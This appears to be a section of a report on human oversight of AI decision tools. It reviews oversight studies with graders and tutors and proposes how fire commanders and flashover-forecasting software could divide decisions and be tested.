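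A joint test can measure *u*, but nobody can yet measure STA because the proposal has no formula for combining the three components and no agreed weights. Even a known STA wouldn't produce a number, since the multiplication sign stands only for "interaction". If the sign is read as ordinary multiplication, the scale is too narrow. STA could then at most double a risk, whereas in Skitka's flight experiment an imperfect aid made students about 14 times as likely to miss the events it failed to announce. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that their case study doesn't validate the term, and that the standard equation can already capture these influences, though analysts may overlook them when using it. For now, STA is more useful as a reminder to ask about operators and training than as a quantity.

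### Oversight as a job

Working conditions, as well as the screen, affect whether people act on a warning. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 experienced graders 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had marked 82 student answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Most started to regrade everything, then found this inefficient and frustrating. They were happier looking for the AI's weak spots or checking borderline fails, and two of the four groups designed a screen with no accept or reject button for individual answers. The workshops explored how people approached and felt about the work, so they provide little evidence about which approach catches more errors.

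*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes eight university tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months. Each reviewed at least five of its conversations with statistics students a week. The workload was manageable, but the tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. Letting them choose which conversations to review made the work more interesting, and a page for sharing odd ones created some sense of community. They still doubted their impact even after the researchers revised the assistant's instructions based on their comments. The researchers concluded that no interface can compensate when overseers' reports don't affect what the system does.

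The eight tutors had no emergencies to handle, so their work was very different from a fire crew's, but that conclusion probably applies to fire crews too. An officer who reports a false alarm and never hears what the vendor did about it has little reason to report the next one.

Gaube and colleagues list time, resources and clear responsibilities among the organizational conditions for oversight. They also distinguish between taking over when the AI fails, catching its errors, and performing better with it than the person or the AI could alone. Commanders can take over only if they can still work without the tool. Nobody knows how much practice that takes, but a department could, for example, run every fourth drill with the tool switched off. Those drills would also provide the unaided scores needed for a joint test.

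A commander's authority to disagree with the software can follow the existing British rule that withdrawing a crew needs less permission than sending one in. A commander who pulls a crew out against the software's forecast shouldn't have to justify the decision on the spot, but one who keeps a crew in against a warning could give a reason over the radio, which takes a few seconds and leaves a record.

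Fire departments shouldn't assume that a tool saves work. El Arab and colleagues found only two reports that evaluated AI agents in live nursing workflows, and no evidence establishing that the agents reduced workload over a whole episode of care. A fire department should count the time spent maintaining detectors and reviewing false alarms, as well as the commander's time at the scene.

### Dividing the work for one fireground tool

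Suppose a department buys a tool for house fires that forecasts flashover and floor collapse from heat detectors, building records and radio traffic. On present evidence, a reasonable division would be:

| Stage | Software | Commander |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collects readings and records automatically, and displays their age | Adds what the crew sees and feels |
| Analyzing it | Forecasts automatically, and displays when the decision would change | Gives a forecast first, but only before an entry |
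| Choosing to enter | Criticizes the stated plan | Decides |
| Choosing to withdraw | Recommends it at once if flashover is near | Decides |
| Acting | Sounds the evacuation signal after approval | Approves the signal and gives all other orders |

The approval in the last row should be the first one the department removes, and only for fires where the commander has reported all residents out. Before the test, the department would decide how many false signals it could accept. It would then compare three arrangements: an automatic signal, a signal that needs approval, and a commander without the tool. It would report results separately for fires in open rooms, fires in closed bedrooms and fires that a crew is spraying with water, because the existing models did badly on fires in closed bedrooms and have never been tested on fires being sprayed. The automatic signal should get more crews out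 in time than a signal that needs approval, and do no worse than the unaided commander on any of the three kinds of fire.

The flashover model has been tested too little to settle this. In tests on real fires, it caught all 22 of the moments before a flashover, but a model that misses 13% of them would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 22. To be 95% confident that the model misses fewer than one in 100, the department would need to test it on about 300 separate flashovers without a miss, and tests on 300 living-room fires would give little evidence of how it performs in closed bedrooms. Most of those fires would have to be simulated, with enough real ones to check that the simulations are realistic.

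Letting software order a crew in would require much more. The fire authority would first have to decide publicly how much danger to firefighters a possible rescue justifies. The software would then have to forecast better than commanders in every group of fires, and its decisions alone would have to be at least as good as those commanders make with its help. The department should also agree in advance on what would return decisions to the commander, such as a missed flashover or an update that nobody has tested with crews.
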